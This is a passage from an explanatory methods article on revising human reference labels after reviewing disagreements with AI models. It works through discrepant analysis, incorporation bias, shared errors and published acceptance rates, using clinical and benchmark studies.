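# Revising clinicians' reference labels with AI feedback: circularity, anchoring and reporting

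## What a reference standard is and why researchers revise it

A reference standard, often called a "gold standard", is the set of labels that researchers treat as correct when they score a diagnostic test or an AI model. A label might record whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a clinic letter mentions seizures, or whether a sentence of medical advice is false. Sometimes a later finding, such as a biopsy result, settles which label is correct. For most of the questions that researchers now put to language models (AI systems that read and produce text), there is no such finding, and the reference standard is what clinicians or other trained readers decided when they looked at the case.

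Those readers make mistakes, so a model will sometimes be right where the label is wrong. Some research groups send cases where the model and the label disagree back to a human reviewer, often with the model's answer attached, and then rescore the model on the revised labels. This can remove real errors, but it also lets the model's output influence the labels used to score it.

### How experts make the labels

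Usually two people label every case without seeing each other's work. For *Extracting epilepsy‐related information from unstructured clinic letters using large language models*, two epileptologists, one with 24 years of practice and one with 6, each read 280 letters and marked every category of information as present or absent. They kept the labels they agreed on and met with the research team to settle the rest.

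Other studies bring in a third person to settle disagreements. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum specialists resolved 5 of their 12 disagreements by discussion and passed the other 7 to a colleague whose decision was binding. That colleague saw only written summaries, so those seven labels rest on less evidence than the others. The tie-breaker can also be one of the original annotators. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, two annotators agreed on 90.3% of 1,700 labels. One of them, a senior neurologist, then decided the remaining 165, keeping their own first answer in 93 cases and choosing the other annotator's in 72. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* used a larger panel of three radiologists and a senior arbitrator.

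Experts can label the same case differently for several reasons. Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed 12 members of teams that build AI for medical imaging. The interviewees attributed the variation to where experts had trained, a personal tendency to call disease or rule it out, and different readings of the instructions. On one project, half the labellers understood a question one way and half another, which ruined at least half of the data. Discussing cases until experts agree does not entirely remove this problem. In *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, pairs of nurses annotated case reports and talked until they agreed. The paper describes the resulting labels as a consensus rather than an objective truth, and warns that some apparent model errors may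 be acceptable alternatives.

### Scoring a model against the labels

Suppose clinicians label 200 scans and a model then reads the same scans. The results fit in a two-by-two table (the numbers are invented).

| | Reference: disease | Reference: no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: disease | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Model: no disease | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the model's answer matches the label, here (32 + 144) / 200, or 88%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of reference-positive cases that the model finds, 32 / 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of reference-negative cases that the model classifies as negative, 144 / 160, or 90%. Many AI papers also report precision, the share of the model's positive answers for which the reference label is also positive, 32 / 48, or 67%. Prevalence is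 the share of cases that are positive, 40 / 200, or 20%. It also depends on the labels, so changing them can change the apparent prevalence of the disease.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In the table, the model gives a positive answer 24% of the time and the reference 20%, so two raters answering independently at those rates would agree in 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 65.6% of cases. With observed agreement of 0.88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. Researchers use kappa mostly to compare two human annotators, and it can be low despite high agreement when one answer is rare. Two experts in *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus* agreed on 92% of 51 items but had a kappa of only 0.29, because nearly all the items were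 correct, which made chance agreement very high.

When a study compares an AI model with clinicians, the researchers fill in a second table of the same kind for those clinicians, called the comparator clinicians. Both tables have the same columns, so an error in the reference can count against either the model or the clinicians.

### The revision procedure

Researchers start with the original reference, which is the set of human labels as they stood before anyone saw the model's output. The model answers every case, and the researchers flag those where its answer differs from the label (24 cases in the table above). A reviewer then looks at each flagged case again, often with the model's answer or written reasoning in view, and either keeps the label or changes it. This second decision is called a re-adjudication. All the labels, changed and unchanged, form the revised reference, which the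 researchers use to recompute all the scores.

Suppose the reviewer agrees with the model in 6 of its 16 apparent false alarms and 2 of its 8 apparent misses. The acceptance rate, the share of flagged cases in which the reviewer adopts the model's answer, is one in three. Accuracy rises from 88% to 92%, sensitivity from 80% to 86%, specificity from 90% to 94%, and prevalence from 20% to 22%. The model's answers have not changed, and nobody has rechecked the 176 cases in which they matched the original label.

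*Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* followed this pattern for screening, the task of deciding from a title and abstract whether a study belongs in a systematic review (a survey of all the research on a question). The researchers flagged a study when all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro or of GPT-5 contradicted the human label. Two trained reviewers then looked at the abstract, the eligibility rules, the original decision and the unanimous model decision. They changed five labels, and every score in the paper uses the corrected labels.

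Studies differ in who reviews the labels. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026) relied on one expert, who had also adjudicated the original labels and helped develop the model's prompts. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, senior medical students made the first labels, and two board-certified emergency physicians decided the cases where the students and the model differed.

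The information given to the reviewer varies just as much. In Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), *Beyond human gold standards*, a fourth reviewer had access to the models' justifications. In blinded review, the other extreme, the reviewer sees neither the model's output nor the original label. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, gave physicians only the patient's notes and the question, to guard against anchoring, the pull of an answer a person has already seen. The instructions also matter, at least when the reviewers are AI models. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, asked AI reviewers to check suspected errors in AI-written consultation notes. With the same model and evidence, the reviewers confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and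 79.0% under a lenient one.

Studies also differ in which cases they review again, and few review them all. Ye and colleagues ranked cases by the size of the disagreement and drew 50 from the ranked list. Vinatier and colleagues planned to check all of the model's negative answers but checked a subset for three of their criteria. A team can also review disagreements without changing the reference standard. The multiple sclerosis study did this, using the review only to understand the model's apparent false positives.

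### Errors in unaided human labels

The case for revision rests on good evidence that even careful human labels contain errors. Much of this evidence comes from data extraction, the step in a systematic review in which people copy details from published studies into a table. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found six studies, with error rates of up to 50%. These rates measure different things. The 50% is the share of reviews with at least one error, whereas a comparison of three reviews that covered the same eight trials found error rates of 8% to 42%, depending on the outcome and the review. In one study, the median error rate was around 25% for both novice and experienced extractors.

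Double extraction, in which two people work independently and then reconcile their tables, reduces errors but still leaves many. In one of the studies that Mathes and colleagues collected, one extractor with a checker made 21.7% more errors than two independent extractors. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compared an automated system with the usual two-person workflow. The humans found 81.7% of the eligible studies at the screening stage. In data extraction, the humans were 79.7% accurate and the system 93.1%, measured against a reference produced by blinded adjudication. A randomised trial with 100 postgraduate students also concluded that double extraction was not enough to minimise errors (*Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis*, 2024).

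Vinatier and colleagues used duplicate extraction with an adjudicator, but when their expert went back to the articles, 21 of 66 labels on data sharing were wrong, as were 10 of 60 on reporting guidelines and 10 of 55 on pre-registration. The expert checked selected articles after seeing where the model had done badly, so these figures are not error rates for the whole reference. Many of the data-sharing corrections reflected uncertainty about the definition rather than carelessness.

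Reviewing labels a second time can change them even when no model is involved. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, clinicians reviewed 3,450 labels of how relevant a sentence was to a patient's question and agreed with about 77% of them. So some of the changes made after a model prompts a review would probably have been made after any review.

Still, a model can find errors that people would probably miss on their own. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested models on removing identifying details from 100 notes from a children's cancer service. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 such details. The models removed 414 more, which were first counted as false positives. An expert checked 49 of these in context and confirmed that all were identifying details, including hospital abbreviations, building names and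 codes for operating rooms. The team then added 227 details to the labels of the ten notes with the largest discrepancies. On those notes, recall under the basic prompt fell from 0.972 to 0.847 because the model had left in many of the newly marked terms. A prompt that named the local categories reached 0.981. Palacios and colleagues concede that the added labels partly credit the models for details the models themselves had found.

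Leaving bad labels in place can also distort measurements of a model's accuracy. Ye and colleagues audited MedCalc-Bench, a public test of computing medical risk scores from patient notes, and judged at least 27% of its test labels likely to be wrong or impossible to compute. On the 50 contested cases, the physicians' own answers matched the original label 10 times and the team's recomputed label 37 times. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the original labels, and the team estimated that those labels understate accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. GPT-4, an older model, partly produced the original labels, so these results support auditing a reference but provide little evidence about how often clinicians err.

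*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on missed errors. Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, 140 of them from a prompt designed to insert a factual error. First-pass annotators (medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers) checked the answers section by section and marked errors. Among the 1,741 sections that all of them agreed contained a claim, they all marked an error in six, and only some of them marked one in 402. GPT-5, prompted to look for factual problems, flagged another 389 that no annotator had marked.

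Cecil and Freedman sent these two groups of sections, along with 43 others, to general practitioners and separately to fact-checkers. The practitioners found an error in 692 of the 834 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. A single first-pass annotator caught only about a fifth of the erroneous sections in the references that include those rulings. GPT-5 caught 71% on the practitioners' version and 80% on the fact-checkers', with a precision of 90% on both. On a reference made only of the sections where the first-pass annotators had been unanimous, the same GPT-5 output had a precision of 2%, and a reader who saw only that result would have dismissed it as a source of false alarms.

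Some of this gap exists because the adjudicators counted faults, such as missing information, that the first-pass instructions had left out. They recorded an error in 65% of their judgements at first reading and in a further 20% after reading comments from the annotators and GPT-5. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but mistaken comment could have swayed the adjudicators. But 35% of the judgements recorded a major error before the adjudicators saw any comments, so the finding that first-pass annotators miss important errors does not depend on GPT-5 having persuaded the adjudicators. GPT-5 also missed errors, including some that the annotators had caught. Apart from a few planted errors, nobody adjudicated the sections that both the annotators and GPT-5 had passed, so the true number of errors may be higher still.

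Cecil and Freedman also ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt, but did not send the new output to the adjudicators. Median precision against the practitioners' reference was 82%, compared with 90% in the original run, and recall was 67%, compared with 71%. The lower figures are not necessarily correct, because some of the new "false alarms" may be real errors that nobody has reviewed. But only the original run had helped select the cases that the adjudicators saw. Diagnostic researchers have long used the term "incorporation bias" for the distortion that arises when a test's result helps determine the reference standard for that test. It is therefore unclear what a model's score means if the model helped choose or change the labels it is scored against.

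## What happens when only disagreements are reviewed

Microbiologists faced this problem long before anyone evaluated language models. To evaluate a new test for an infection, laboratories compared it with an older test, ran a third test on the specimens where the two disagreed, and rescored the new test against the corrected results. They called this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. It is the same as the revision procedure described above, except that a laboratory test takes the reviewer's place. The main objections to it date from the 1990s.

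### Discrepant analysis and its critics

Retesting only the disagreements became popular for infections such as chlamydia. The usual reference standard for chlamydia was cell culture, which almost never gives a positive result for an uninfected person but misses some infections. Newer tests that copy and detect the bacterium's DNA find some of these missed infections, but a study that treats culture as the truth counts them all as false positives. Retesting the disagreements seemed an obvious way to correct this. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, traced the practice back to at least 1984 and listed published examples for ten infections.

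The data came from 324 people at clinics in China and Taiwan. The test under evaluation was an immunoassay, which uses antibodies to detect the bacterium.

| | Culture positive | Culture negative |
|---|---|---|
| Immunoassay positive | 20 | 7 |
| Immunoassay negative | 3 | 294 |

Against culture, the immunoassay had a sensitivity of 87.0% (20/23) and a specificity of 97.7% (294/301). The ten disagreements were then settled by a DNA test, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). PCR agreed with the immunoassay in 4 of the 7 cases where only the immunoassay was positive and in 1 of the 3 where only culture was positive. This raised sensitivity to 92.3% (24/26) and specificity to 99.0% (295/298). Retesting a disagreement either leaves it in place or turns it into an agreement, so, as Alonzo and Pepe point out, the new test's sensitivity and specificity can only rise or stay the same.

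The 294 specimens that were negative on both tests also had PCR results, and two were positive. Counting those two as infected lowers sensitivity to 24 / 28, or 85.7%, which is below its value before the disagreements were settled. Alonzo and Pepe preferred a reference that counts a specimen as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, which gives a sensitivity of 82.8%. On that reference, sensitivity would have been 66.7% if nine of the 294 (about 3%) had been PCR-positive. Specificity would hardly have changed, because the sample includes so many uninfected people. When a disease is rare, a few infections that both tests miss can change sensitivity more than settling all the disagreements does.

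Hadgu (1996) published the first objection, arguing in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* that the method biases sensitivity and specificity upwards even when a perfect test settles the disagreements. Miller (1998) demonstrated the same bias algebraically and with numerical examples, as did Lipman and Astles (1998) in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*. Lipman and Astles found that the bias usually, though not always, favoured the new test. Its size depended on the accuracy of all three tests and, especially for sensitivity and precision, on how few of the specimens were abnormal.

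Defenders of reviewing only disagreements could answer that leaving the reference alone also biases the scores. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, compared the two biases under conditions realistic for a DNA test for chlamydia. They studied retesting only the specimens with a positive new test and a negative culture. The bias in specificity was small and generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone. The result for sensitivity was less predictable because it depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly lower.

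Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the favourable verdict on specificity and used a published example to show overestimates large enough to matter clinically. Hadgu's more basic objection was that a new test should play no part in deciding who has the disease, however small the resulting bias. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, took a middle position. They agreed that resolution always raises the scores, but showed that either the resolved or the unresolved score can be closer to the truth, depending on where the reference standard's errors fall. Julius Schachter published an outright defence of discrepant analysis in 2001, when most of the literature was already critical.

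The two sides of this dispute were partly addressing different questions. Green and colleagues asked which estimate is closer to the true value, and the answer depends on the numbers in each study. Hadgu asked whether a score still measures accuracy when the test helped define the correct answer, and a small bias in one example does not settle that.

### The definition with an arbiter test

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, gave the method a formal definition. Let X be the result of the new test, Z₁ the result of the imperfect reference test and Z₂ the result of a third test, the arbiter, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. If X and Z₁ agree, their shared result is the final label. If they disagree, the arbiter's result is the final label. In one line:

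final label = XZ₁ + X(1 − Z₁)Z₂ + (1 − X)Z₁Z₂

When a third test resolves only the disagreements, the final label is the majority result of the three tests, including the test under evaluation. Alonzo and Pepe's alternative also combines several imperfect tests, but it leaves out the test under evaluation.

Including the new test in the final label has a large effect even if the three tests make their errors independently. In Subtil and colleagues' example, the new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the reference and the arbiter each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and 10% of patients are infected. If an infected patient tests positive on the new test, the final label is positive unless both other tests miss the infection, so it is positive 84% of the time. If the new test is negative, both other tests have to be positive, which happens 36% of the time. Among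 infected patients, the final label therefore tends to match the new test's result, even when that result is wrong. The new test has less influence among uninfected patients because the other two tests are rarely positive. When the new test gives a false positive, the final label is positive only about 10% of the time.

However, this example is also the strongest case for discrepant analysis. Scored on the reference test alone, the new test has an apparent sensitivity of 56% and an apparent specificity of 86%. Discrepant analysis changes these to 94% and 89%, much closer to the true 90%. Subtil and colleagues concluded that discrepant analysis generally came closest to the truth of the four methods they compared in this setting, although they considered overestimates more dangerous than underestimates in medicine. Apparent sensitivity rises so much because the infection is rare. About 43%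 of the reference test's positive results come from uninfected patients, and each time the new test correctly calls one of these patients negative, it appears to have missed an infection. The arbiter is negative for 95% of uninfected patients, so it corrects most of these false positives.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 systematic review of methods, advises against discrepant analysis in general because its estimates are biased. Laboratories have kept using it, partly because it is cheap. *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* (2018) cites limited budget and time as the reason. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022) used DNA sequencing to settle disagreements between two tests and reported 100% sensitivity for chlamydia in urine. Infections that both tests missed could not have lowered that figure.

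### How the review changes both scores

The same reasoning applies to a model and a set of human labels, and for a task with two possible answers it needs only four quantities:

- *d* is the share of all cases in which the model and the original label disagree.
- *a* is the acceptance rate for those disagreements.
- *q* is the share of those disagreements in which the model is actually right.
- *s* is the share of all cases in which the model and the original label are both wrong, so that no disagreement appears. These are the shared errors.

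If the model disagrees with the original human labels in a share *d* of cases, the reviewer adopts the model's label in a share *a* of those disagreements and keeps the original in the rest. The model then counts as wrong only where the reviewer kept the original label, so it scores 1 − *d*(1 − *a*). The original labels count as wrong only where the reviewer changed them, so they score 1 − *ad*.

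The same groups of cases determine true accuracy. The model and the human labels are both wrong in the shared errors. With two possible answers, exactly one side of each disagreement is right, so the model is wrong in a share 1 − *q* of the disagreements and the human labels are wrong in the remaining share *q*.

| | Score on the revised reference | True accuracy | Score minus true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
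| Model | 1 − *d*(1 − *a*) | 1 − *s* − *d*(1 − *q*) | *s* + *d*(*a* − *q*) |
| Original human labels | 1 − *ad* | 1 − *s* − *dq* | *s* − *d*(*a* − *q*) |
| Model's lead | *d*(2*a* − 1) | *d*(2*q* − 1) | 2*d*(*a* − *q*) |

A perfect reviewer accepts the model's answer exactly when it is right, so *a* equals *q*. The model's lead is then correct, but both scores are too high by *s* because nobody reviewed the cases where the model and the label agreed on a wrong answer. This is Hadgu's point about the perfect third test, expressed in terms of accuracy.

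The two revised scores always add up to 2 − *d*, whatever the reviewer decides. Before the review, the original labels score 100%, because they are the reference, and the model scores 1 − *d*. Each time the reviewer accepts one of the model's answers, the model gains one case and the original labels lose one. In the earlier example of 200 scans, the model gained 4 percentage points, so the original labels fell from 100% to 96%. If the reviewer accepts the model's answer in more than half of the disagreements, the model will score higher than the original labels, even if it is actually less accurate.

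If a reviewer is equally likely to make a mistake whether the model or the human label is right, the mistakes pull the two scores together. When the reviewer picks the wrong side in a share *e* of disagreements, the measured lead is the true lead multiplied by (1 − 2*e*). For example, if the model's true lead is 6 percentage points and the reviewer errs 10% of the time, the measured lead is 4.8 points. The reviewer's mistakes can create a lead where none exists only if they favour one side.

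The guarantee that scores cannot fall applies only to the model whose disagreements the reviewer examined. A different model, or the same model with another prompt, can score lower because it may have missed items that the reviewer added. In the de-identification study by Palacios and colleagues, recall under the basic prompt dropped when the team added new labels. A revised reference can therefore distort a comparison between two models if the reviewer examined only one model's disagreements.

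### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a model and a group of clinicians each label the same 1,000 cases with 90% accuracy, and their errors are independent. On average, the cases divide as follows.

| | Clinicians right | Clinicians wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 810 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 90 | 10 |

There are 180 disagreements, so *d* is 18%. The model is right in half of them, so *q* is 50%, and *s* is 1%. With these values fixed, the scores on the revised reference depend only on the acceptance rate.

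| Acceptance rate | Model's score | Original labels' score | Model's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.0% | 100.0% | −18 |
| 25% | 86.5% | 95.5% | −9 |
| 50% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 0 |
| 75% | 95.5% | 86.5% | +9 |
| 100% | 100.0% | 82.0% | +18 |

If the reviewer sides with the model in 50% of disagreements, as a perfect reviewer would, the model and the clinicians correctly tie, but both score 91% instead of their true 90%. If the reviewer sides with the model in 75% of disagreements, the model appears to make about a third as many errors as the clinicians, although the two are equally accurate.

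A reviewer could reach a 75% acceptance rate without being careless, by correctly adopting the model's answer in all 90 cases where the model was right and wrongly adopting it in 45 of the 90 where the clinicians were right. The revised reference would then contain 55 errors (45 new ones and the 10 shared ones), compared with 100 in the original. A team could truthfully report that the review had removed almost half of the errors and still publish a false 9-point lead for the model. For this comparison, whether the remaining errors favour the model matters more than how many there are.

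The published counts would not reveal the problem. A reader would see 180 disagreements, 135 of which the reviewer decided in the model's favour. A perfect reviewer would produce the same counts if the model were right in 135 of the 180, and the 9-point lead would then be genuine. To tell the two situations apart, a reader needs evidence about the reviewer's decisions from outside that review. The acceptance rate varies with the task, the instructions and what the reviewer sees.

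Microbiologists worried most about arbiters that tend to make the same mistakes as the new test, which raises *a* above *q*. *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (2002), a review by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, covers evaluations of DNA tests for chlamydia. Some evaluations settled disagreements with a second DNA test aimed at a different part of the bacterium's genetic material, and these reported specificities above 99%. Evaluations that used an antibody-based arbiter, or culture with no resolution, reported 94.1% to 99.5%. The difference is in the direction critics would expect, though the choice of arbiter may not explain all of it because these were different studies.

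A related pattern appears in *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods* (2017), which evaluated a PCR-based panel for gut infections. Four earlier studies had used other PCR-based tests to settle disagreements between the panel and conventional methods, but the paper did not accept these tests as independent arbiters. The arbiter generally agreed with the panel when only the panel had found a pathogen, but more often agreed with the conventional method when only that method had found one. It thus tended to confirm whichever result was positive, a different bias from simply favouring the new test and one that an overall acceptance rate would hide.

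### Why shared errors raise the scores

In the 1,000-case example, the model and the clinicians were both wrong in only ten cases, because their errors were independent and 10% of 10% is 1%. In general, *s* equals the product of their error rates plus the covariance of their errors, which is how much more often they are wrong together than they would be by chance. The next table keeps both at 90% accuracy and increases the overlap between their errors.

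| Shared errors | Disagreements | Both scores with a perfect reviewer | Model and original labels at 75% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 18% | 91% | 95.5% and 86.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 95% | 97.5% and 92.5% |
| 8% | 4% | 98% | 99.0% and 97.0% |

As the overlap grows, the scores move further from the true 90%, while the false lead at 75% acceptance shrinks because the reviewer has fewer disagreements to misjudge. At 8% overlap, the reviewer has only 40 cases to examine and may well conclude that the original labels were good. A model that reproduced every human error would score 100% and never trigger a review.

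Two equally accurate models can get very different scores, because the procedure raises a model's score when it makes the same errors as the clinicians who made the labels. If both models are right 90% of the time, but one makes errors independently of the clinicians and the other shares most of its errors with them, they would score 91% and 98% even with a perfect reviewer.

Subtil and colleagues suggest that diagnostic tests might share errors because they have a similar biological basis, or because they all detect severe cases more easily than mild ones and so miss the same patients. Their analysis shows that when discrepant analysis overestimates the new test's accuracy, more overlap between the errors of the new test and the reference makes the overestimate larger. By contrast, two tests that detect different subgroups of patients tend to miss different people, which lowers *s*.

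A model and a clinician could make the same errors for several reasons. A barely visible tumour is hard for both to detect, and neither can recover a relevant fact that a clinic letter leaves out. A model trained on labels made by the clinician's team, or under the same ambiguous instructions, may also have learned that team's mistakes. The MedCalc-Bench labels that Ye and colleagues audited came partly from GPT-4, so a later model with similar tendencies could repeat some of the original errors and have them counted as correct. The size of *s* in such studies has to be measured, and it will differ between tasks.

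An invented example from Hawkins and colleagues shows how moderate overlap affects sensitivity and specificity. A new test and a reference test agree on 2,200 of 3,000 specimens. Both are wrong on 150 of those 2,200, so *s* is 5% of the 3,000. In the 800 disagreements, the new test is right 410 times. A perfect arbiter applied only to the disagreements would produce the following scores.

| | Before resolution | After resolution | True value |
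|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 98.6% | 95.6% |
| Specificity | 40.0% | 61.3% | 53.1% |
| Accuracy | 73.3% | 87.0% | 82.0% |

Accuracy after resolution is too high by exactly 5 percentage points, as the formula predicts. Sensitivity is too high by 3 points and specificity by 8, because the shared errors are not spread evenly between diseased and healthy cases. Here the resolved scores are all closer to the truth than the unresolved ones, as Green and colleagues might have hoped, but a reader could not tell that from the disagreements alone. The researchers know both *d* and *a* at the end of the review. To estimate *s*, someone has to check cases on which the model and the label agree, though a random sample can be enough.

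### More than two classes

The derivation relied on one side of every disagreement being right. That fails when there are three or more possible answers, because the model and the original label can both be wrong in different ways. If the correct stage of a disease is II, the model may answer III and the original label may be I. The reviewer still sees such a case, so it is not a shared error in the sense used here.

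Let *u* be the share of disagreements in which neither the original label nor the model is right. The original label is then right in 1 − *q* − *u* of the disagreements, so the model's true lead is *d*(2*q* + *u* − 1). A perfect reviewer who can write in a third answer still gets the lead right, but both scores are still too high by *s*.

If the reviewer can only accept the model's answer or keep the original label, every disagreement in which both are wrong counts as a success for one of them. If the reviewer decides all the other disagreements correctly and splits these cases evenly, the lead remains correct, but both scores are too high by *s* + *du*/2. If the reviewer usually resolves these cases in the model's favour, the model also gains a false lead, even though the reviewer never rejects a correct human label.

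The number of classes also affects how often errors coincide. Suppose the same 1,000 cases have five possible answers, errors are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the four incorrect classes. Of the ten cases that both sides get wrong, only 2.5 on average will have the same wrong answer, so *s* falls from 1% to 0.25%. If a perfect reviewer can write in a third answer, both sides will score 90.25%. If the reviewer has to choose between the two existing answers, and splits the cases where both are wrong evenly between the sides, each will score about 90.6%.

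Wrong answers are seldom spread so evenly. On a scale with ordered grades, most mistakes probably land one grade away from the correct one, and if the model and the clinicians both tend to grade too low, they will often choose the same wrong grade. Five classes then offer little more protection than two. Numerical questions have many more possible answers, so an identical error is less likely unless both sides misapply the same rule. Letting reviewers give a third answer is also more useful for these questions. In the audit by Ye and colleagues, three of the physicians' 50 answers matched neither the original label nor the recomputed one. A reviewer limited to those two values would have had to mark one of them as correct.

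## How often annotators accept the model's answer and which way labels change

Published rates at which annotators accept the model's answer range from below 30% to about 90%. Some of this variation probably comes from differences in the task, in how researchers chose the cases to flag, and in what reviewers could see. A single rate is hard to interpret because a careful reviewer and a credulous one can produce the same figure. The direction in which labels change provides some further information and largely determines which scores change.

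### The rheumatology trials

Courvoisier and colleagues gave eight small open-source language models the abstracts of 1,020 rheumatology trials. The models decided whether each trial tested a drug and extracted the number of randomised patients. Two reviewers had already done both tasks independently, and a third had settled their disagreements. Whenever at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the human label, a fourth reviewer rechecked the abstract and could read the models' justifications.

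This reviewer changed 38 of 88 flagged labels (43.2%) on the drug question and 18 of 45 (40%) on sample size. Of the 38 changes on the drug question, 37 went from drug to non-drug and one went the other way, so the number of trials labelled as drug trials fell from 447 to 411.

The paper puts the accuracy of the original human labels on the drug question at 96.3% (982 of 1,020), counting as errors only the 38 labels that the fourth reviewer changed. This assumes that all 932 unflagged labels are right, although nobody rechecked them. If 2% of them were wrong, there would be about 19 more errors and the accuracy would be 94.4%. The calculation also assumes that the fourth reviewer decided all 88 flagged cases correctly. If some of the 38 changes were mistakes, the original labels were more accurate than the paper suggests.

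The models' scores depend on the same assumptions. When at least four of the five models agreed on an answer, it was right in a median of 97.8% of abstracts, compared with 96.3% for the human labels. But every abstract on which four models contradicted the human label went to the fourth reviewer, who could turn an apparent model error into a success. The human figure also covers all 1,020 abstracts, while the models' figure covers only those on which at least four models agreed, a median of 86.6% and presumably the easier ones.

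The first two reviewers had disagreed on most of the flagged abstracts, so the label under review was often the third reviewer's decision on a hard case. A fourth person who had never seen the models' answers would probably have changed some of those labels too. The trigger for review was also fairly weak, because an abstract could be flagged when four of the eight models disagreed with the human label and the other four agreed with it.

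### Rates from other studies

Several other groups have counted how often the model was right when it contradicted a human label. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether hospital notes mentioned a stay in a long-term care facility during the previous year, then reread the notes where it disagreed with the human reader. In *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, a domain expert reviewed disagreements between a trained model and student annotators. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) examined the apparent errors of two models. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a panel of four specialists read an AI judge's rationales before settling its disagreements with the radiologists about how to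 score chatbot answers.

| Task | Disagreements reviewed | Model right, according to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying arguments (o3-mini) | 35 | 29% |
| Classifying arguments (GPT-4o) | 31 | 42% |
| Intent of messages in a smoking-cessation programme | 15% of the test set | 39% |
| Long-term care residence | 44 | 84% |
| Scoring answers about radiology reports | 65 | about 90% |

In the smoking-cessation study, the humans alone were wrong in 39% of the test-set disagreements, the model alone in 55%, and both in 6%. In the training data, the model disagreed with only 0.7% of the labels, but the expert found the humans alone at fault in 59% of those cases. A model trained on a set of labels reproduces nearly all of them, and the few it contradicts may be the ones most obviously inconsistent with the rest. A high acceptance rate can therefore come from a model that rarely disagrees with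 the labels.

A larger review used photographs from ImageNet-1k, a standard image-recognition test that assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 of these images from 625 classes, allowing several labels per image. Annotators then rechecked the 2,972 images whose new labels left out the original one. They saw four answers in random order, without their sources: the new labels, the original label, GPT-4o's prediction and a prediction from SigLIP 2, another image model.

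GPT-4o had given a valid answer that disagreed with the new labels on roughly half of these images. Annotators confirmed its answer, or combined it with the existing labels, in 52.6% of the disagreements on single-label images and 49.5% of those on multi-label images. These totals are similar, but the outcomes within them differ, and can be calculated from the paper's other percentages.

| Outcome of the second look | Images with one label | Images with several labels |
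|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer replaced the new labels | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Annotators combined GPT-4o's answer with the new labels | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Annotators kept at least some new labels and did not add GPT-4o's answer | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Annotators rejected both | 16.5% | 3.0% |

On images with several labels, "acceptance" mostly meant adding an object that the first annotators had left out, so their own labels could still be correct. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, later described the half of disagreements that were not resolved in GPT-4o's favor as cases in which the annotators had been right. This overstates how often the annotators were right, at least for single-label images, because in about one in six disagreements neither their answer nor GPT-4o's was kept.

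A chemistry study shows how much the acceptance rate can vary even with one reviewer and one system. Chemists identify the crystalline compounds in a powder from the pattern in which it scatters X-rays. Software usually proposes the mixture that fits the pattern best. *Automating Chemical Reasoning in High‐Throughput Phase Identification With a Probabilistic, LLM‐Guided Framework* (Dartsi, Walters and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also takes into account whether the mixture makes chemical sense, partly by using ChatGPT. An expert who had judged 762 best-fit proposals satisfactory or unsatisfactory then reconsidered 80 of them, 40 from each group, alongside the new system's choice.

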